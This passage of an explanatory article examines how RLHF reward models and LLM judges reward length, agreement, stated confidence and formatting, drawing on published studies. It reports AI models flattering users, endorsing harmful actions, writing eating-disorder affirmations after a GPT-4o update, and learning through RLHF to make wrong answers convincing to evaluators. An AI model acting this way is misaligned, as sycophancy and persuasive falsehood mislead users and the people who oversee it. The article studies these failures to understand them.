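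The correction removes the entire effect of length on the judge's decisions, so it cannot separate padding from useful detail. Even so, verbose models did better in the original ranking than they did with the public.

### Newer reward models can penalise length

By 2026 some of the best reward models had developed the opposite fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on grade-school mathematics, where an answer's length doesn't affect whether it is correct. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation, raising its average length to 477 words.

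The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, using the concise version and then the verbose one. Without a length bias, the two rates would match.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
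| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. When the correct solution was two and a half times as long as the wrong one, DeBERTa scored it higher 83.7% of the time, so its apparent accuracy came from length. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. The AllenAI model scored the wrong solution higher in 44% of these cases, up from 19% when the correct solution was concise.

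A reader might well prefer the concise solution to the verbose one, so a reward model can reasonably score it higher, but it shouldn't penalize wordiness more than a wrong answer. Some of the lost accuracy may come from errors in the padding, since a small model wrote it and could have introduced mistakes that deserved a lower score.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the preference data. The developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and seem to have overcorrected. The five-model comparison can't establish this by itself, because DeBERTa also differs from the others in architecture and general ability. Singhal's experiments test cause and effect better, because they changed the data while keeping the same base model. Balancing the WebGPT pairs was enough to remove the positive correlation. His team also trained a reward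 model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where a brief refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer.

RLHF therefore has no built-in preference for long answers. A reward model learns to favour longer or shorter answers depending on which helped it separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Similarly, rats rewarded for responding to the quieter of two noises responded more as the noise got quieter still. The reversal also fits Staddon's argument about one-sided errors. Adding verbose rejected answers to a dataset supplies the missing examples of answers that are too long, and adding too many could make the model prefer answers that are too short. Nobody has yet tested this by varying the number of verbose rejected answers and measuring the length the model prefers.

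### How much of the old bias remains

On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they may partly reflect questions that deserve long answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same general instruction, the average correlation for the newer models ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. Singhal's reward models had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 on a similar measure, although the prompts and the model writing the answers were different.

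Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest of these newer correlations, at 0.13, yet it also gave lower scores to verbose mathematics. A reward model can score longer ordinary answers slightly higher and still score deliberately padded ones lower. The direction of the bias depends on the kind of answer as well as the training data.

Language-model judges now differ in the same way. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured the padded answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers (−0.12), though on 50 pairs that is a margin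 of only six. When Soumik cut a complete answer short, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even those that didn't favour padding usually chose the longer answer when it contained something the shorter one lacked.

Policies still learn to write more. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. This doubled the average response length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Much of the added length was unnecessary, since training that discouraged long responses achieved comparable or better results with almost no growth. However, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty can make a policy overconfident.

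A longer response is also weaker evidence of a length-biased reward than it was in 2023, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes responses that grew rapidly during RLHF even though the reward model was given only the final answers. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, and NVIDIA's researchers distinguish it from reward hacking because the policy was using more reasoning to reach higher-scoring answers. Detecting a preference for length in such a model requires measuring the final answer's length separately from that of the reasoning.

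## How do agreement and flattery raise the reward?

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because someone has to judge what the answer should have been, and researchers use the word for several behaviours. One is agreeing with a false claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) recorded GPT-4 confirming a user's guess that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Another is validating the user's conduct. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user who found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable", while a human replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. Models also praise users or their work more than is deserved, which Shapira and colleagues list as another form of sycophancy.

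A model can be prone to one of these behaviours and not another. Cheng and colleagues tested eight models on requests for personal advice and found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic and GPT-4o among the most. SycEval, an earlier benchmark that checks whether models change their answers when a user pushes back, ranked the same two models in the opposite order.

### Following the user's lead

Sharma and colleagues looked for unearned agreement and praise in five assistants available in 2023: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They asked each assistant to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. Comments on the same argument were more positive when the prompt included "I really like the argument" or "I wrote the argument", and more negative when it included "I really dislike the argument".

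The assistants also deferred to users on facts. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even if the user added "but I'm really not sure". The assistants left some user errors uncorrected. For example, when a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, Claude 2 wrote about Plath's imagery, even though it could identify Donne as the author.

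Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, but this doesn't show that the feedback caused their sycophancy. Sharma's team therefore examined the preference data.

### What raters chose

The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

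P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, estimated from the raters' choices. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with these feature comparisons in place of the hidden score. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs outside its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same comparisons.

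Matching the user's beliefs ranked first among the features. All else equal, an answer that matched them won about 56% of the time. In other versions of the analysis, this feature was always among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. Authority and empathy ranked just below agreement, while friendliness, politeness and optimism ranked in the lower half, so a pleasant tone alone apparently counted for less than agreement.

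An answer that wins 56% of comparisons has a reward advantage of only about 0.24 points. But with β = 0.1, that advantage multiplies the odds of the answer by about 11.

The regression doesn't show why raters preferred agreement. Some answers that agreed with the user may have been preferred because the user was right, which is often the case, and GPT-4's judgment of which answer was more truthful controls for accuracy imperfectly.

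Raters also prefer validation, but their preference is clearer for a sympathetic manner than for uncritical advice. Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public preference datasets and compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones. The preferred answers offered more emotional reassurance and used more tentative language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions, or to suggest only ways of coping when the user could have changed the situation.

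On 3,027 advice questions, eight models gave emotional validation in 76% of their answers on average, compared with 22% for humans. But reward models learn from preference data, not from human advice, so the gap doesn't show that the models' answers went beyond the range of that data.

### Well-written falsehoods

To test how evaluators weigh agreement against truth, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty by Claude 2's estimate of how likely each was to be true. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

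The team prepared three replies to each. The first was a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." The second corrected the user and explained why. The third defended the misconception. To make it convincing, the team generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest.

Claude 2's reward model scored the false reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model rewards agreement, because the false reply was also longer and gave reasons. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45% of the time.

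Crowd workers without internet access then chose between the false replies and the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the misconception, so the experiment measured how often a good argument for a falsehood misled people, not any pleasure they might take in hearing their own opinions confirmed.

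### Mixed results from optimisation

A reward model that sometimes prefers falsehoods can still make a very sycophantic policy less sycophantic. Sharma's team applied best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, to a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness, and used Claude 2's reward model to choose the answers. As N increased, the answers became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or repeat a wrong attribution.

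During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the policy came to repeat wrong attributions more often, and its feedback on users' arguments came to depend more on whether the users liked them. Misattributions therefore fell in one procedure and rose in the other, even though both used the same reward model. The two procedures also used different starting models and prompts, and the team left the interaction between reward and optimisation method to future work.

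The reward model could have discouraged sycophancy more than it did. When researchers added an opening exchange before scoring, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers.

In a harder test, they instructed the policy to defend the misconceptions and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 replies. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always preferred truthful replies would have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the replies was truthful. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored a false reply above the truthful ones available.

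### When users rate answers about themselves

People who click thumbs-up in a chatbot are often rating advice about their own lives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often models endorse what users do and how people respond to that endorsement (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*).

One study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and measured how often they endorsed the user's action, counting only answers that clearly took a side. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. They also endorsed harmful, deceptive or illegal actions 47% of the time. On general advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher".

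The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The chart labels each model's result with its difference from the human rate, and the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero, so a ratio is impossible there. The average differences for the three sets of prompts are 48, 51 and 47, and their mean is also about 49. If so, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the advice answers that took a side, more than twice the human rate. If the 48 for advice were instead a percentage increase over the human rate, the models' rate would be about 58%. Many answers took no side, and for the typical model, only 885 of its answers to the 3,027 advice questions counted towards its rate.

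The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either supported them or disagreed. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The team had modified the chatbot to be either affirming or critical.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of affirming replies 9–15% higher. In the live chat and one of the imagined disputes, they also reported 6–9% more trust in the model and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described the affirming models as objective, fair or honest.

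Cheng's team also varied the style of the replies. A warm, human-like style did not significantly raise the quality ratings, and it did not change how strongly the replies affected people's judgment of the dispute. People responded to replies that took their side, whether or not the tone was friendly. This fits the low weight on friendliness in Sharma's regression.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for affirmation. Either way, a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score the affirming reply higher.

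### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already used such ratings in a reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday 27 April, it had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, gives a fuller explanation. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself,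 but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 1 point and raises its score from user ratings by 2 points. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery lowers the total by 0.7 points. If the main signal's share drops to 60%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points, even though both scores are the same as before.

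It makes sense to include user ratings because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also tend to reward agreement. The new model went well beyond compliments by validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

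OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because a small group of users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call". The user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Pleasing users counted as success on these measures, so the trial was unlikely to reveal a model that pleased them too much.

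The episode is good evidence that a change in training can quickly make a widely used model more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and made several changes in the same update.

### Was it there before RLHF?

Other evidence suggests that models learn much of their sycophancy before RLHF. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and his colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies in which a user expressed an opinion, then asked a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Larger models sided with the user far more often. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and models with no RLHF showed the same tendency. Perez's team suggested that this was to be expected, because internet text contains many conversations between people who share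 views.

Readers on the LessWrong forum argued over the graph, which some had wrongly cited as proof that RLHF increases sycophancy. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base models, which had learned only to predict text, sided with the user little more than half the time, and larger ones did so no more often than smaller ones. Davinci, a version of GPT-3, sided with the user 53.7% of the time, and an OpenAI researcher reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4.

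OpenAI's fine-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 agreed with the user more than 90% of the time in an earlier run by nostalgebraist. Only text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO, so reinforcement learning can't explain both results.

Perez asked whether the two studies got different results because they scored the answers differently. He had counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was more likely, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged that answer's probability. Repeating the analysis with Perez's method gave much the same result, and so did using a prompt closer to Anthropic's. The most likely remaining explanation is that the companies trained their base models on different text, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

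Perez's results show that a model can become sycophantic without RLHF, but they don't show whether the reward also favours sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues accept that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and that earlier training probably contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained.

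In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models through every stage of training. They used SycEval to measure how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, Perez's questions to measure agreement with opinions, and the advice tests from *Social Sycophancy* to measure validation and similar behaviour.

| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised training | After preference training |
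|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Validation in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
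| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

*Higher scores mean more sycophancy. On the opinion test, 50% is neutral.*

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The big increases in validation, between 27 and 35 points, came before preference training. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose another 11.7 points in a final stage of reinforcement learning, which uses tasks with checkable answers rather than human preferences.

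These results seriously challenge the view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in models like these. But all three models learned from fixed pairs of answers, using DPO or a similar method. None went through reinforcement learning against a reward model of human preferences, as Claude 2 did. Some scores also had little room to rise, since SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time before preference training.

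The supervised stage may have passed on the effects of earlier RLHF. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the supervised data. Recent base models could also learn sycophancy from chatbot answers on the internet. But the models that Perez tested in 2022 could not have learned it from ChatGPT, which came out at the end of that year.

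Yang's team also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared each model's internal activity on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and used the average difference as a measure of sycophancy. Artificially increasing this activity made two of the three models clearly more sycophantic but had little effect on OLMo 3. By this measure, supervised and preference examples were about equally sycophantic, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples.

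In all three families, however, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on the same measure. The preference labels therefore favoured sycophancy, even though training on them usually added little to what the models had already learned.

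## How do confident wording, lists and headers raise the reward?

Confident wording and formatting are easier to test than agreement with the user because they can change without changing what an answer claims. Researchers can add a hedge to a finished answer or remove its bold type, then check whether its score changes.

### A confidence rating at the end

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward scores. They used RewardBench, a benchmark that supplies a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, and added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They then attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to one copy of an answer and "Confidence: 2" to another. They chose the high ratings at random from 7 to 10 and the low ones from 0 to 3, so the ratings carried no information about the answer.

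The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high rating, whether the answer was labeled as preferred or rejected in the benchmark. When the team put high ratings on the rejected answers and low ratings on the preferred ones, the models scored the rejected answers higher much more often than they had without ratings.

Rejected answers aren't always wrong, and one in the test sensibly explains how to clean and polish a car. It is also unclear what the reward models were responding to. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical ratings, so a model may treat a confidence score of 9 as a good mark for the answer rather than a statement of certainty. In a similar test, Fein and colleagues switched to "low", "medium" and "high" because some reward models favoured particular numbers.

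When confidence was expressed in words instead of numbers, the level the reward model preferred depended partly on whether it had picked the correct answer. The rank correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the best of the five models. It was 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and zero for DeBERTa. The better reward models therefore don't favour stated confidence entirely regardless of accuracy, but the connection is weak.

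### Do policies learn to state more confidence?

Leng's team compared two models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the models' confidence ratings varied before training but were mostly near the top of the scale afterward.

The team then ran PPO themselves and measured calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps. If a model is overconfident in every group, its accuracy plus its calibration error equals its average stated confidence. The last column of this table shows that sum for Llama 3 8B on the same questions.

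| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 92.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 93.7% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for a rating | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 99.7% |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 89.1% |

Ordinary PPO hardly changed the average rating. Calibration error fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. The paper's results for Llama 3 show better calibration on most of the tests, although the paper describes ordinary PPO as making calibration worse.

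Confidence ratings rose much further when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a rating, so that the reward model scored the ratings too. Average confidence then reached almost 100%. On a set of maths problems that the model had to answer without showing its working, its accuracy was 10.5% and its calibration error was 89.5 points. These add up to 100, as they would if the model rated every answer 10 out of 10.

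For the last row, the team trained the reward model further to favour high confidence ratings on preferred answers and low ones on rejected answers. With the same prompts, average confidence fell to 89.1%. Only the reward model differed between the two runs, so this is good evidence that the inflated ratings came from the reward.

The effect was much smaller in Mistral 7B, which the team trained with a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate. Its average confidence rose from 93.7% to 95.3%, and by about as much when no training prompt included a request for a rating.

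### The cost of a hedge

Most answers don't end with a confidence rating, so doubt usually has to be expressed in the wording. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on four sets of questions covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning.

They argue that a reward model that knows the subject should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. On this view, hedging can reasonably lower the reward for a correct answer slightly, but it should raise the reward for a wrong one.

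| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 31 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 23 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27 points |

*Averages over the four sets of questions.*

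The five models preferred wrong answers without the hedge in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on general knowledge, which chose the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the correct answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time when both were stated directly, but 46% of the time when the correct one was hedged. A policy trained against it would often get a higher reward for a direct wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

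On the maths questions, the four newer models scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version at least 99% of the time, even on questions where they had ranked a wrong answer first. They therefore penalised hedging whether or not they could identify the correct answer, though it might be sensible to do so only when they could.

The direct answers in this test were plain statements, so the results show a penalty for doubt. They don't show that a reward model would score an answer higher for sounding more certain than usual, as a supernormal stimulus would require. Leng's comparison of high and low ratings has the same limitation. The rise to almost 100% confidence during PPO is better evidence of a preference for extreme confidence, although a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room for exaggeration.

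### Errors that raters miss

Reward models could have learned this penalty from people. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five language models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Crowd workers, who did not see these instructions, checked the answers for errors. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

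| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

*Share of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals.*

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. In the cautious answers, they found errors at more than half the researchers' rate, but in the assertive answers they found them at less than a tenth of it. Many probably didn't check claims that sounded authoritative, although they had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

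The researchers' own figures are rough because the 300 answers covered five styles, including simple and complex language. Each style had about 60 answers, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between the crowd workers and the researchers on assertive answers.

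A separate group of crowd workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. Across all the answers, quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may simply sound more assertive. But a rater who misses errors in assertive text will choose it more often in a comparison, and the reward model will learn from that choice.

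Hosking's team also compared five finished models. Llama 2 13B, the only one trained with reinforcement learning on its own answers, was more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. The team calls this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether training makes errors harder to spot. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge the results within a time limit. RLHF made people more likely to approve of the work but did not make it more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by about 24% on the questions and 18% on the programs.

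The team then replaced the learned reward with a perfect one, which gave credit to an answer only if it was correct and to a program only if it passed every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the explanations were often unconvincing and people marked themselves as unsure, because the perfect reward gave no credit for explaining an answer well. Wen and colleagues concluded that the imperfect reward had taught the first models to exploit human weaknesses, but the lack of credit for explanations may account for part of the difference in approval.

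A later critique identified faults in the study's original training setup, which weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The critique doesn't affect the human judgments. People approved more of the wrong answers, so the study still shows that evaluators' approval can rise when accuracy does not. However, it didn't isolate confident wording from other ways of making a wrong answer persuasive.

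### Bold type, lists and emoji

Formatting can help readers, as when a recipe is split into numbered steps, but evaluators may also reward it when it doesn't help. In an example from *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a user asked for the category of a news headline. Two models replied "Arts & Culture", and the preferred reply was the one in bold.

Zhang's team first looked at existing preference data. In Chatbot Arena votes, people favoured longer answers, answers with bold text, lists or exclamation marks, and answers that opened with a word like "Sure". GPT-4's choices generally showed the same patterns more strongly, and also favoured emoji and links, which people's choices did not. The answers differed in many other ways too, so these patterns don't show that formatting caused the preferences.

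To test each feature, the researchers collected 200 answers containing it and removed it, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. An evaluator with no preference would choose the version with the feature half the time.

| Evaluator | Bold | List | Exclamation mark | Link | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 97.3% |
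| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 28.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 55.0% |

*Share of pairs in which the evaluator preferred the formatted version, counting a tie as half.*

All five evaluators strongly favoured bold text, but they did not share a preference for decoration in general. Skywork-Critic nearly always chose the version with emoji, while FsfairX usually chose the one without. As with length, the direction of the preference seems to depend on the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that FsfairX's preferences largely matched the patterns in its training dataset. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, preferred lists more strongly than the original did.

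Formatting could also reverse GPT-4's choice between two different answers. In one example, both answers correctly said that a 60-metre building casts a shadow of about 148.5 metres when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 chose the one with more formal notation, but switched to the other after the researchers put parts of it in bold. Zhang's team describe this as style outweighing better content, though both answers were correct and a reader could reasonably have chosen either.

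The controlled test did not include people, so the evidence that they reward formatting for its own sake is weaker than the evidence about GPT-4 and the reward models.

### A strong preference from a few hundred pairs

To find out how much data it takes to create such a preference, Zhang's team started with a set of GPT-4 comparisons and deleted every pair that contained bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a new reward model on each mixture.

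| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

*The pairs added for each column contained only that feature.*

The 0.70% in the last row amounts to a few hundred pairs. These pairs have such a large effect because the two answers in each differ only in this feature, so it explains every choice, and no other pair in the data contradicts it. Singhal and colleagues similarly found that reward models seemed to learn most of their length bias from a small set of easy examples.

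Even without added pairs, the reward model chose bold text 57.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting the formatted examples doesn't fully remove the bias, which the reward model could have inherited from the chatbot it was built on. But 57.5% is only 115 of 200 pairs, not far from what chance could produce.

### How policies exploit it

The researchers used these reward models to select answers and to train chatbots. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. With answers from Llama 3 8B, a reward model biased towards bold text and lists raised the share of selected answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The increases were modest because the chatbot already used a lot of formatting.

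Training had a larger effect on an earlier version of the model that had received only supervised training and almost never used bold. The team tried PPO, single-round DPO, and three-round DPO, in which the updated policy wrote new answers for the reward model to label each time.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with a list | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
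| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Another team's DPO in several rounds | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| Another team's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

The one-round and three-round versions used the same number of prompts, so the extra formatting did not come from more data. In each round, the policy produced answers with more of the features that the reward model scored highly, and was then trained on those answers.

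The teams in the last two rows had not planted any biased pairs. They started from the same supervised model and used reward models trained on larger collections of ordinary preference data. One of their policies used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in Zhang's deliberately biased experiment. Ordinary preference data can therefore create a preference for formatting, as a small number of planted pairs can.

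The win rates suggest that the answers also improved, but some of the gain may come from formatting, because the judge, GPT-4, tends to rate answers with bold text and lists more highly, and the win rates were corrected only for length. On school mathematics, where formatting doesn't affect the score, three rounds of DPO raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.5%, while PPO lowered it to 73.6%.

Fewer than 2% of the answers in the preference datasets that Zhang's team examined contained bold text, so a far larger share of these policies' answers contained it. This doesn't show that any single answer had more bold text than the formatted answers in the data, which is what exaggerating a cue would mean. Counting the bold phrases in each answer would test this, but the researchers recorded only whether an answer had any.

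### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to public votes, so a model could climb the ranking through its style. In August 2024 the organisers introduced a version of the ranking called style control, which adds measures of style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄).

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. The four x terms compare their answers on length, headers, bold text and lists, and each w is the weight voters gave to one of these features. For length, x is first calculated as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens differ by 0.5, while answers of 1,100 and 900 tokens differ by 0.1. The organisers then put the four features on a common scale so that their weights could be compared.

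Length had the largest weight, at about 0.25, compared with about 0.02 or 0.03 each for headers, bold text and lists. When the organisers left length out of the formula, the weight on lists rose to about 0.11, because answers with lists also tend to be long. Much of voters' apparent preference for lists therefore came from their preference for longer answers.

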